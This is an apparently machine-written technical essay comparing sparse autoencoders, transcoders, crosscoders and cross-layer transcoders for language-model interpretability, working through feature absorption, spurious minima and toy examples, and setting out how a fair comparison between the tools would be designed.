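Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, researchers should already be able to use them to do something new, on a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. By early 2025, SAEs had mostly failed this test at unlearning (removing a piece of knowledge from a model), probing and steering. These experiments all used SAEs. The team added transcoders and crosscoders in a parenthesis, without a separate argument, and hoped to explain their thinking in more detail later. They found it very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made progress on the core problems.

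All four tools are likely to share some problems because their latents all read and write along fixed directions. This suits a model whose features are directions, but if the model represents something as a curve or a surface, each tool has to approximate it with many separate latents.

The pressure towards sparsity causes another problem, called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents a Border Collie by adding a "dog" direction and a "Border Collie" direction. A dictionary can describe this with two latents, or with one latent whose decoder vector is the sum of both directions:

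```
two latents:   1 × dog + 1 × collie      L0 = 2
one latent:    1 × (dog + collie)        L0 = 1
```

Both solutions give identical predictions, but the second uses fewer latents, so training favours it. The "dog" latent then stays off for Border Collies, so it represents "dogs other than Border Collies". The arithmetic is the same whether the two directions lie in an activation that an SAE reconstructs or in an MLP output that a transcoder predicts.

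Ameisen and colleagues found a related problem, feature splitting, in their own CLT. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent covered only some of the prompts, and the latents became narrower as the CLT grew. They consider both SAEs and CLTs "flat", meaning that neither can represent broad and narrow concepts side by side. They worked around the problem by grouping related latents by hand.

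Researchers also label the latents of all four tools in the same way, by looking at the texts that activate them. Ameisen and colleagues checked some of their labels exactly by running the model on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a latent they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" was actually a latent for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The label on a CLT latent can therefore be wrong in much the same way as the "living room" label on an SAE latent.

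### What the unified theory proves

Tang and colleagues tried to derive such failures from the template itself. They assume that the input and the target are both weighted sums of the same true features:

```
input = W_p · f        target = W_r · f
```

Here f lists how strongly each of n features is present, and the columns of W_p and W_r are the features' directions in the input and the target. For an SAE the two matrices are the same, and for a transcoder they differ. For a crosscoder, each column joins a feature's directions in several layers. Tang and colleagues also assume that features are independent and extremely rare, each present with a probability of at most 1/n, so that on average no more than one is present at a time. The loss is then close to a sum of separate errors, one for each feature d:

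```
loss ≈ Σ_d M_d · ‖w_r[d] − W_dec · σ(W_enc · w_p[d])‖²
```

The vectors w_p[d] and w_r[d] are the feature's columns in W_p and W_r, and the weight M_d depends on how often the feature occurs alone and how strong it is.

They prove that this loss is piecewise biconvex. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and vice versa, but not necessarily when both change. Training can therefore get stuck at a spurious minimum, where adjusting the encoder or the decoder alone brings no improvement even though a better solution exists.

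Their example is an SAE with two latents, of which only one can be active at a time, and two features in the directions (1,0) and (0,1). One latent responds equally to both features and always predicts (½,½), while the other never fires:

```
error on (1,0):  (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½
error on (0,1):  (0 − ½)² + (1 − ½)² = ½        total = 1
```

A perfect SAE would have an error of 0, but changing only one of the matrices can't achieve that while the latents keep responding to the same features. Suppose an MLP turns (1,0) into (0,1) and (0,1) into (1,0). A transcoder with the same weights as the SAE also predicts (½,½) for both inputs, and it has the same total error and the same limitation.

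Tang and colleagues prove that such spurious minima are common. There is one for every way an encoder can divide the features among the latents, provided some latent gets more than one feature. Some solutions reconstruct the data perfectly, with zero loss, but contain none of the true features. When concepts form a hierarchy, such as dogs and their breeds, the spurious minima also include solutions with feature absorption.

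If the assumptions hold, one can predict without testing that transcoders and crosscoders have such bad solutions. Tang and colleagues don't prove where training converges, so one can't infer how often it will end in a bad solution. They also acknowledge that real features may be correlated, may not be single directions, and may occur together much more often than the theorems allow.

The theory is also harder to apply to transcoders, because it requires every feature in the target to already have a direction in the input. This allows an MLP to give an existing feature a new direction, but not to create a feature by combining others. Combining features is a large part of what researchers hope to see in an MLP. For example, an MLP might compute that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a combination that need not have had its own direction in the MLP's input. The theorems therefore cover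 only the part of a transcoder's task that most resembles an SAE's.

Tang and colleagues also tested the tools on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered if its similarity to at least one encoder vector was above 0.95.

| Tool | Features recovered | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 0.981 |
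| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 0.982 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 0.940 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.205 |

The SAEs' scores differ more from one another than the TopK SAE's score does from the transcoder's. The results list no activation function for the transcoder or the crosscoder, so their lower scores may have little to do with what they were trained to reconstruct. Each feature was present 1% of the time, ten times as often as the theorems allow, so about ten were present at once. BatchTopK did as well as TopK on this data, but it recovered almost nothing in Korznikov and colleagues' simpler setting, where 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions. Even among SAEs, a result on one kind of artificial data may not hold on another.

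Tying some latents to known features during training slightly improved recovery of the remaining features for all three tools, by 2.7 percentage points for the TopK SAE, 1.3 for the crosscoder and 1.5 for the transcoder.

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who helped create AxBench, holds a milder version of the one-method view. He thinks it unfair to call SAEs and transcoders the same, because a transcoder approximates a computation and an SAE approximates a representation. But he thinks they share a philosophy that a sparse version of a model can be faithful enough to explain the model. He worries that greater sparsity makes an SAE's approximation less exact, and that many different dictionaries can fit the same data equally well. Both worries would also apply to a sparse approximation of an MLP.

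### The case for several methods

Olah distinguishes SAEs from transcoders by what researchers want to learn from them. An SAE models a representation, so if its latents are clear and together account for an activation, they validly describe what the activation contains. That description may do little to explain how the model computes anything, but it won't mislead anyone. A transcoder models a computation, so it can have clear latents and make accurate predictions but still be wrong about how the model gets from input to output.

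A small example shows the difference. Suppose an MLP writes (0,2) whenever the first number in its input is 1, and ignores the second number. In the training texts the two numbers are always equal, so the input is either (1,1) or (0,0). Three transcoders with one latent each, all with the decoder vector (0,1), then predict the output perfectly. They differ when a new text produces the input (0,1):

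```
                      value on (1,1)    value on (0,1)
encoder (2,0)               2                 0
encoder (0,2)               2                 2
encoder (1,1)               2                 1
correct value               2                 0
```

Only the transcoder with the encoder vector (2,0) uses the same number as the MLP, but the training data don't favor it. An SAE on the MLP's output would receive (0,0) for the new text and correctly activate no features. The SAE can't be wrong about the cause of the output because it doesn't model the cause.

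Transcoders therefore have to use the same mechanism as the model, a standard that SAEs don't have to meet. Olah calls this mechanistic faithfulness and distinguishes it from simplicity. A tool that uses many latents where one would do makes the model harder to understand, but what researchers learn from it can still be true. An unfaithful tool leads them to a false explanation, which may fail on unfamiliar inputs, where they most need to rely on it. Olah expects this danger to be limited, because a transcoder has to match the model's true signal after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. He nonetheless built a small example in which a transcoder learned a different mechanism from the model's, and asked readers to treat the note as preliminary.

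Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders because they wanted to describe a circuit in a way that holds for every input. The fixed connections between transcoder latents make this possible, but SAEs on either side of an MLP do not. The researchers also found which tokens would directly activate a latent by multiplying its encoder vector by the model's vector for each token in the vocabulary.

They tested this by trying to explain latents in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, without reading any of the texts that activated them. For one latent in the ninth layer, they took a text that strongly activated it and traced which earlier latents contributed. The vectors of those earlier latents indicated a semicolon at the current position, and a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis before it. The researchers guessed that the latent responded to semicolons inside academic citations. They then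 read the texts and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Ameisen and colleagues adopted transcoders for a similar reason. They regard SAEs as a poor fit for circuit analysis "because they decompose representations rather than computations". They also prefer "feature" to "latent" for a transcoder's units because they think it better captures the units' role in a computation. Their argument doesn't assume that transcoders avoid the known defects of SAEs.

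They chose the cross-layer version mainly to make circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path in which every latent stood for Copenhagen and each activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into latents in layer 1. Shorter paths are also less fragile, since a single missing latent can break a long path and stop researchers from tracing it back.

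CLTs also left less of the model unexplained. In one example, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with a CLT, but only 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest began at error nodes. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial explanations, the CLT scored 0.80 and the per-layer transcoders scored 0.78. The drawback is that a CLT's causal structure differs from that of the network it replaces.

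### How far each case goes

We should expect methods with the same template to share a failure only if the template causes it. The argument for absorption assumes only that concepts form a hierarchy and that training rewards using fewer latents, so it applies to transcoders too. The DeepMind finding that dense probes did worse on SAE reconstructions doesn't directly apply, because it concerned what an SAE lost from the residual stream, which a transcoder doesn't try to reconstruct. A transcoder may lose something equally important from the MLP's output, but the SAE experiment didn't measure that.

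A description that fits several methods can also be too broad to settle whether they are the same method. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) defines an interpretability tool as a set of units, a rule for turning activations into those units, and a set of interventions. SAEs and transcoders fit this definition, but so do causal methods that work quite differently. Fitting the definition is therefore not enough reason to count a failure of SAEs against the other methods.

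Dhor and Chen say SAEs trained with different seeds disagree because the SAE loss covers only the activations at one layer and leaves out the calculations that produce or use them. They propose that whatever a dictionary can express at one layer, it should still be able to express after the model applies the next layer. Adding a penalty for breaking this rule brought the results from two halves of their data 41% closer together on their main measure. The evidence is mixed, however, because a gap they had found in SAEs reversed when they selected latents by variance. Their diagnosis applies only partly to transcoders, whose loss includes one of the missing calculations, the MLP, but not attention, which the rule also covers.

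Practical results don't always carry over between the tools either. Dunefsky and colleagues compared how much each tool harmed a model's predictions at a given sparsity, and found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on MLP outputs in three older models. On Gemma 2 2B, however, *Gemma Scope* reported that transcoders did more harm than SAEs. The Google researchers suggested that transcoders might work less well with newer kinds of MLP, that JumpReLU might help SAEs more than transcoders, or that either team's code might contain mistakes. If the suggestion about JumpReLU is right, improving a component that both tools share can help one more than the other.

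The argument from purpose has limits too. Ameisen and colleagues built their CLT to study computation, and its latents still split. Transcoders also have not fully delivered the benefit that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted most, which was reading connections between latents from the weights alone. An attribution graph describes only a single prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections from the weights, they found most of them hard to understand, partly because interference connects many unrelated latents. Arithmetic was an exception, with latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" having readable connections to one for answers ending in 5.

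Olah's distinction also puts ordinary crosscoders on the same side as SAEs, rather than separating SAEs from all three newer tools. Both reconstruct the activations they read, so both model representation. A weakly causal crosscoder models both representation and computation, since its latents reconstruct the layer they read from and also predict later ones. Only transcoders and CLTs are entirely on the computation side, and Olah himself defines transcoders as "SAEs that read in a layer's input and predict its output", so he regards them as a kind of SAE with a new use.

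The two views can be compatible because they apply different tests. Olah asks whether a tool gives a true account of the model's mechanism, while Smith and colleagues ask whether it lets anyone do something they couldn't do before. A transcoder could be a different method from an SAE and still fail Smith and colleagues' test. But the failures of SAEs at probing and steering are weak evidence that transcoders will fail it, because people adopted transcoders mainly for tracing circuits.

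### What DeepMind released afterwards

In December 2025, nine months after its pessimistic post, the DeepMind team released Gemma Scope 2, which includes all four tools. The project required about 110 petabytes of stored data, and the tools have more than a trillion parameters in total (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team wrote that fundamental work on SAEs and similar tools was still a low priority, but that it hoped the community would find the release useful.

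The team recommends SAEs on the residual stream for steering and for finding features linked to a behaviour, and transcoders for circuit analysis, a division much like Olah's. But its terminology is closer to the one-method view. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues call transcoders "closely related to SAEs" but say they have a different objective, and they discuss crosscoders and CLTs under the heading "Multi-layer SAEs".

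The training procedure links the tools even more closely. To save time, McDougall and colleagues started their crosscoders and CLTs from tools they had already trained on single layers. When a crosscoder started from several SAEs, its decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their original directions throughout training. The team took this as a sign that the SAEs' latents were good approximations to what the crosscoder needed. Another possible explanation is that moving the vectors would have brought little improvement. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs scored well on several tests even when their decoder vectors had to stay close to random starting points. Either way, a crosscoder trained like this may inherit defects from its starting SAEs.

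McDougall and colleagues are less excited about new SAE architectures than about large-scale circuit analysis and practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour. Their open problems include finding practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, and using per-layer transcoders to find circuits that don't depend on the input. The second problem was Dunefsky and colleagues' main reason for studying transcoders 18 months earlier, and Neel Nanda is an author of both papers.

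## Judging each failure by the assumption behind it

Olah's test and DeepMind's test can give different answers about whether a transcoder is a new method, so classifying it doesn't settle which SAE failures to expect from it. A third view judges each failure separately and leaves open whether the methods are the same. On this view, a negative result about SAEs applies to another tool if that tool keeps the assumption that produced the failure. If the tool drops the assumption, the result is weak evidence about it, and someone has to repeat the test on the new tool.

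Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with partly random copies. They point out that researchers could freeze the encoder or decoder of a transcoder or crosscoder in the same way, but they haven't done this themselves and don't claim that the gaps they measured would be the same size in those tools.

### Five ways to group four tools

There are at least five reasonable ways to decide whether two tools are the same method, and each sorts the four tools differently.

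| Criterion | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Architecture | All four together, since each has an encoder, sparse latents and a decoder |
| Training objective | SAEs with ordinary crosscoders, which reconstruct what they read; transcoders with CLTs, which predict something else |
| Thing explained | Four separate tools: one activation, activations from several layers or models, one MLP, all the MLPs |
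| Intended use | SAEs for detecting and steering concepts; crosscoders for comparing layers or models; transcoders and CLTs for tracing circuits |
| Assumptions | Different groups for different assumptions |

An engineer who maintains training code can reasonably treat all four as one method, while a researcher choosing a tool for circuit analysis can treat them as several. The last row is the most useful for predicting failures because the cause of a failure in one tool may or may not be present in another.

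*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) comes close to this approach. It treats SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as one family and traces several of their limitations to shared assumptions. All three tools rest on the assumption that features are directions, and all three use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, so each should have trouble if the sparsest description isn't the clearest.

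Other limitations in the same list are based only on measurements of SAEs. When OpenAI researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a problem for the whole family, but the size of the loss depends on which signal the tool replaces and how well it fits that signal. The GPT-4 figure therefore doesn't predict how much a transcoder would worsen a model's predictions.

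Two SAEs can also rest on different assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what each sparsity function assumes about the data. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only a concept that a flat boundary separates from everything else. A TopK latent fires only when its score is among the k highest, so it can isolate some concepts that no flat boundary could. But TopK's fixed number of active latents suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, and concepts can differ in this. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one.

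Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable. Their argument is about encoders, which transcoders also have, so a TopK transcoder should have the same difficulty as a TopK SAE whenever the concepts in the MLP's input need different numbers of dimensions. For this failure, a TopK SAE has more in common with a TopK transcoder than with a ReLU SAE.

### Colour and shape in one latent

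Critics of methods that study one activation at a time have described four small cases in which an SAE finds the wrong units. In one case, which can be worked out exactly, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape independently. Let b, r, s and c be mutually perpendicular unit vectors for blue, red, square and circle. The activation for a blue square is then b + s, which has length √2.

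An SAE with four latents can reconstruct all four objects perfectly in two ways. It can have one latent per object, or it can have two latents for colours and two for shapes. On a blue square, the costs are:

```
                    one latent per object     separate colour and shape
active decoders     (b + s)/√2                b and s
latent values       √2                        1 and 1
L0                  1                         2
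L1 cost             √2 ≈ 1.41                 2
```

The combined latents score lower on both measures, so training favours them even though the model uses colour and shape separately. They are also easy to build. An encoder vector of √2(b + s) with an offset of −√2 gives √2 on a blue square and 0 on the other three objects. Weakening the sparsity penalty wouldn't help much, because both sets of latents reconstruct perfectly and any nonzero penalty therefore gives the combined latents a lower loss.

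Now let an MLP read the same activation and write the colour and the shape in new directions b′, r′, s′ and c′, again at right angles. A transcoder has to turn b + s into b′ + s′. It can use the same encoder vectors as the SAE, with decoder vectors such as (b′ + s′)/√2:

```
one latent per object:       √2 × (b′ + s′)/√2 = b′ + s′     L0 = 1    L1 = √2
separate colour and shape:   1 × b′ + 1 × s′ = b′ + s′       L0 = 2    L1 = 2
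```

The losses are identical, so this failure carries over. It also applies to a crosscoder, because each latent's decoder vectors become longer by the same factor in both solutions. When a commenter raised this point, the researchers who devised the case agreed that plain transcoders and crosscoders have similar problems to SAEs. They still regarded both as a step in the right direction because they use information from more than one place in the model.

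A transcoder does avoid this merging if its MLP uses only one of the two properties. Suppose the MLP writes b′ for anything blue and r′ for anything red, whatever the shape. A "blue" latent and a "blue square" latent that writes b′ then each add 1 to the sparsity penalty, so the penalty no longer favours merging. The separate solution also needs only two latents instead of four. An SAE on the MLP's input would still merge colour with shape because it has to reconstruct both.

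A CLT could bring the problem back. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 writes only the colour and the MLP in layer 6 writes only the shape. Two per-layer transcoders need one active latent each, and merging colour and shape wouldn't lower the L0 of either. A CLT can use a single "blue square" latent that writes b′ in layer 5 and s′ in layer 6, which reduces the total L0 from 2 to 1. This is only a prediction from the arithmetic, but it shows that a CLT can have a failure that per-layer transcoders avoid, even though both are meant to describe computation.

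Merging is a more serious problem for a transcoder than for an SAE that people use only to see which concepts are present. An attribution graph with four object latents would suggest that the model treats each object as a separate case. Some people doubt that merging is a serious failure, because a user can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on a later latent to get the effect of redness, so no information is lost. This objection has some force for the SAE, but neurons also contain all the information, and the purpose of a decomposition is to find the pieces the model uses.

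### Curves and unused directions

Another of the four cases concerns patterns in the data that the model never uses. For example, a network could take two input numbers, x and y, and treat them as unrelated, even though (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve in its training data. An SAE may devote its latents to short pieces of the curve, because then only one or two latents need to be active at a time. Someone reading those latents would learn about the data but might mistake the pieces for units of the model.

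A transcoder doesn't necessarily do better. If an MLP only rotates the plane, the outputs lie on a rotated copy of the curve, and a transcoder can match each piece of the old curve with a piece of the new one. A crosscoder trained before and after the MLP can do the same. The original write-up of the case also concedes this. A skip transcoder would avoid the problem because its direct linear path can perform the rotation exactly, without using the latents. An ordinary transcoder would avoid part of the problem if the MLP used x and ignored y, since differences in y alone would not affect the target.

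In a related case, the model does use the curve, but at a different resolution from the SAE's. An SAE might cut the curve into 500 short pieces while the model uses 100 directions, most coarser than the SAE's and a few much finer. The activation alone doesn't show where the model uses the finer detail. A transcoder gets some of that information from its target. If the MLP's output changes quickly along one stretch of the curve, errors there add more to the loss, so training should assign more latents to it. Stretches that produce similar MLP outputs can share a latent. But a transcoder covers only one MLP, and an attention sublayer or a later MLP may depend on detail elsewhere. A crosscoder has less of an advantage over an SAE because it has to reconstruct the curve at every layer it covers, whether or not anything uses it.

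The last case is about where researchers place the tool. Suppose an MLP uses ten neurons to compute a function close to x². The neurons span ten dimensions, but the matrix after them uses only one direction, the combination that approximates x². An SAE trained on the neurons will probably find other directions, which exist only because the network needed ten neurons to build the function. In a large MLP that computes tens of thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons, nobody could easily tell the useful directions from the by-products.

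A transcoder avoids these by-products because it maps the MLP's input to its output without using the neurons' activations. SAEs trained on the MLP's output and SAEs or crosscoders trained on the residual stream avoid them too. The failure therefore depends more on which activations a tool is trained on than on the type of tool.

The transcoder still has to approximate x² with latents that are themselves simple functions. With ReLU latents, four of them give a fair match between 0 and 1:

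```
x² ≈ 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.75)
```

The error is at most 1/64, but all four latents are active when x is above 0.75, and none of them represents "x squared". A label such as "x is above 0.5" would describe when a latent fires but not what the four compute together. One of the researchers expected plain transcoders to struggle here for this reason, but thought they would probably manage.

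| Case | Transcoder | Crosscoder on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape merge | Escapes only if the MLP's output depends on one of them | Doesn't escape |
| The data contain a pattern the model ignores | Escapes only if the pattern doesn't affect the MLP's output | Doesn't escape |
| The dictionary has the wrong resolution | Partly escapes, for one MLP | Little improvement |
| Neurons contain by-products of x² | Escapes, but may need many latents | Escapes, as does an SAE at the same site |

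The researchers doubted that the plain version of any public technique could handle all four cases. This is a weaker claim than that every technique fails in every case, and the table is consistent with differences between tools.

### Deriving absorption

Feature absorption, as with the earlier "dog" latent that stays off for Border Collies, is the best-studied failure with a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it and traced it to hierarchies, where a child feature never occurs without its parent. In a toy experiment, they trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made the second feature appear only when the first was present. The first latent stayed off whenever the second feature appeared, and the second latent's decoder vector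 became the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the two unrelated features were still correct.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Google SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent points only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but it compensates by firing about five times as strongly as the general latent usually would. Switching it off affected the model's spelling answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed its "starts with S" component, switching it off had almost no effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

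A proof sketch from a training programme for alignment researchers, *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, shows why sparsity pushes towards this solution by small steps. Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. The number δ measures how far absorption has gone, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The encoder vectors are p − δc and c, and the decoder vectors are p and c + δp:

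```
parent alone:       values 1 and 0         prediction = p
parent and child:   values 1 − δ and 1     prediction = (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c
```

Both predictions are perfect for every δ. When the child is present, the latent values add up to 2 − δ, so increasing δ lowers the L1 penalty. At δ = 1 the parent latent is off, which is the one-latent solution from the Border Collie example. A TopK tool has no L1 penalty, but complete absorption frees one of its K slots for another latent.

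Crosscoders and CLTs weight each latent's value in the sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder vectors, so absorption lowers the penalty less than it would without the weighting. The child's decoder vector grows to length √(1 + δ²), which makes the total penalty (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This still falls from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

For a transcoder, suppose the MLP reads p and c and writes p′ and c′. The encoder vectors can stay as they were, and the decoder vectors become p′ and c′ + δp′:

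```
parent alone:       prediction = p′
parent and child:   prediction = (1 − δ)p′ + (c′ + δp′) = p′ + c′
```

The latent values are the same as before, and so is the saving. The proof sketch predicts absorption in transcoders and crosscoders simply because they also rely on sparsity. The calculation supports that prediction, provided the MLP writes something for the parent as well as for the child. If an MLP responds to dog breeds but writes nothing about dogs in general, its transcoder has no "dog" contribution to absorb.

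The order of the layers could also limit absorption in a CLT. Suppose the parent first appears in layer 3, where it starts to affect the MLP outputs, and the child can't be detected until layer 6. A child latent in layer 6 can't write to layers 3, 4 and 5, so the parent latent has to stay on to reconstruct their outputs, and L0 wouldn't fall if the child latent absorbed the parent's later contributions. This limit doesn't apply to an ordinary crosscoder, because its latents can use a late layer to reconstruct an early one.

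Sharing an assumption doesn't mean sharing a failure to the same degree. *HiPACE* (2026) studies a different kind of absorption, in which the dictionary keeps the shared parent direction and loses what distinguishes the children. Unlike the absorption in Chanin and colleagues' example, this creates an error, so it pays off only if sparsity matters enough. With k active children, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α, one can recover the paper's threshold by comparing two costs:

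```
one latent per child:    error 0       sparsity cost λk
one shared latent:       error kα²     sparsity cost λ

the shared latent is cheaper when λ > α²k/(k − 1)
```

For two children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose an MLP doubles the differences between the children, so that α = 1 in its output and the threshold there is 2. With λ = 1, an SAE on the MLP's input would lose the children, while a transcoder for the same MLP would keep them. Both involve the same trade-off, but the results differ because the SAE is trained to reconstruct the MLP's input and the transcoder is trained to predict its output.

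### What the measurements show

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured absorption directly. They trained TopK SAEs and transcoders to produce the same MLP outputs in three small models. They then used SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs, to estimate how often general first-letter latents were absorbed by narrower ones. Averaging their scores over the layers they tested gives the following, where lower is better:

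| Model | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 4 layers | 30.0 | not tested | 31.4 |
| Pythia 160M, 6 layers | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 layers | 45.1 | not tested | 46.1 |

The scores vary widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In the first layer of the Llama model, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7. In the last layer tested, the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Skip transcoders had less absorption than SAEs in 7 of the 18 layers and more in the other 11. The first layer also strongly affects the averages. Without it, the Llama averages are 40 for the SAEs and 52 for the skip transcoders, and the Pythia averages are 19 and 37.

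Paulo and colleagues call these results noisy and conclude that transcoders can show absorption just as much as SAEs. They argue that a transcoder changes only the objective, and that this can't correct inefficiencies in training. Yet their introduction lists absorption among the ways transcoders are better, which the scores don't support. The results confirm the prediction that transcoders would show absorption, but they are too erratic to show whether transcoders or SAEs have more of it.

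Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for crosscoders or CLTs. The closest evidence is the feature splitting in Ameisen and colleagues' CLT, which shows latents becoming too narrow, but not a narrow latent firing in place of a general one.

If absorption comes from a shared assumption, a remedy that changes that assumption should work for every method that shares it. Matryoshka training makes the earliest latents in a dictionary reconstruct the whole target by themselves, so a general latent that fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover raises the training loss. DeepMind used a version of it for all the tools in Gemma Scope 2, including the transcoders and crosscoders. Paulo and colleagues also expected it to help both SAEs and skip transcoders.

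### When nobody knows the cause

Absorption is an unusually favourable case because researchers can derive it with a few lines of algebra. Carrying a result over from SAEs to another method requires knowing its cause, and most negative results on SAEs have no known cause.

There are at least three proposed explanations for why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, and each leads to a different prediction of how well two transcoders will agree. Tang and colleagues' theorems suggest that training gets stuck in one of many poor solutions, which should also happen to transcoders. Dhor and Chen's explanation, that the SAE's loss covers too little of the model, applies only partly to transcoders. Hindupur and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the encoder's assumptions and the data, in which case the sparsity function may matter more than the type of tool.

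Sharkey and colleagues note that SAEs often have no small set of latents for a concept that people care about. The model may not use the concept in the form people expect, the training text may have contained too few examples, or the dictionary may be too small. The last two causes would also affect a transcoder trained on the same text with the same number of latents. If the model doesn't use the concept in the expected form, a transcoder would probably lack it too, but it would be correct to do so.

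Even within one study, findings can have different causes. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that partly random SAEs do well on probing because a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a concept by chance. This explanation depends only on dictionary size, so it is also a good reason to distrust probing results for a transcoder of that size.

Korznikov and colleagues are less sure why reconstruction is good. In one SAE, most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions after 5% of training, yet the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end. They suspect that the encoder mainly learns to choose useful combinations from a large random set of decoder vectors, but they say they have not confirmed this. A transcoder's encoder would also have to learn which inputs lead to which outputs, and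 random decoder vectors might or might not make that harder.

This rule has many gaps, but unlike judging all the tools together, it shows what is missing. When researchers know the cause of a failure, they can make a prediction before they train anything, as they did for absorption. When there are several candidate causes, they can look for an experiment in which those causes would produce different results. When no one has a plausible cause, a failure in SAEs is a reason to run the same test on a transcoder rather than assume it will fail too.

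### What a fair test has to hold fixed

A test of whether a failure carries over should change the training objective and as little else as possible. The SAE and the transcoder should have the same target, normally the output of one MLP. Comparing a residual-stream SAE with a transcoder would mix the effects of the objective and the site, and the x² case shows that the site alone can create or remove a failure.

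Even when an SAE and a transcoder both reconstruct the MLP's output, the SAE encodes that output while the transcoder encodes the MLP's input, so a concept may be easier for one of them to detect before training begins. Linear probes on both activations would show how much this matters, and a second SAE trained on the MLP's input would also help.

The SAE and transcoder being compared need the same number of latents, because some failures require a large enough dictionary. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 latents to represent each colour and shape separately, but 100 to represent every combination. A small SAE might therefore look better than a large transcoder only because of its size. The two also need the same L0. Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents tended to be usually right when they fired but to miss many words. With a high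 L0, they tended to miss fewer words but to be wrong more often.

Both tools in a comparison should use the same sparsity function and the same training text. Hindupur and colleagues' results depend heavily on the sparsity function. On training text, Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. A transcoder trained on chats could easily beat an SAE trained on web pages at detecting refusals because of the training text rather than the method.

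Korznikov and colleagues also trained all their SAEs with the same starting weights, order of training examples and other settings, and repeated their main comparisons with three seeds. Researchers can copy most of this for a transcoder, but not the usual SAE practice of starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. For a fair comparison, both tools would have to start with independent encoders and decoders, even if that made the SAE slightly worse.

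CLTs and crosscoders are harder to match. A CLT has extra decoders, so it can't match a set of per-layer transcoders in both the number of latents and the number of parameters. Researchers would have to run the comparison twice, once with equal latents and once with equal parameters. A failure that appeared in only one comparison could be due to size rather than to the cross-layer design.

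## Whether transcoders recover a model's own units better

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina came close to meeting these conditions in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026). They built a small language model whose MLPs consist of sparse, readable units, then trained an SAE and a transcoder to produce the same MLP output with the same number of latents. Because they knew the true units, they could measure how well each tool had found them.

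### A language model with known units

The model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step keeps only the 8 strongest on each token:

```
MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))
```

Each neuron has a key, the row of V_in that determines which inputs activate it, and a value, the column of V_out that the neuron adds to the stream. Every MLP output is therefore a weighted sum of at most 8 known value vectors.

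The neurons are also interpretable. In Korznikov and colleagues' automated interpretability test, 100 random neurons scored 87%, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. All 20 neurons the researchers inspected by hand followed a clear pattern. For example, one fires on loud noises and another at the moral of a story. On 15 of 16 prompts, fewer than 50 neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and the median was 12.

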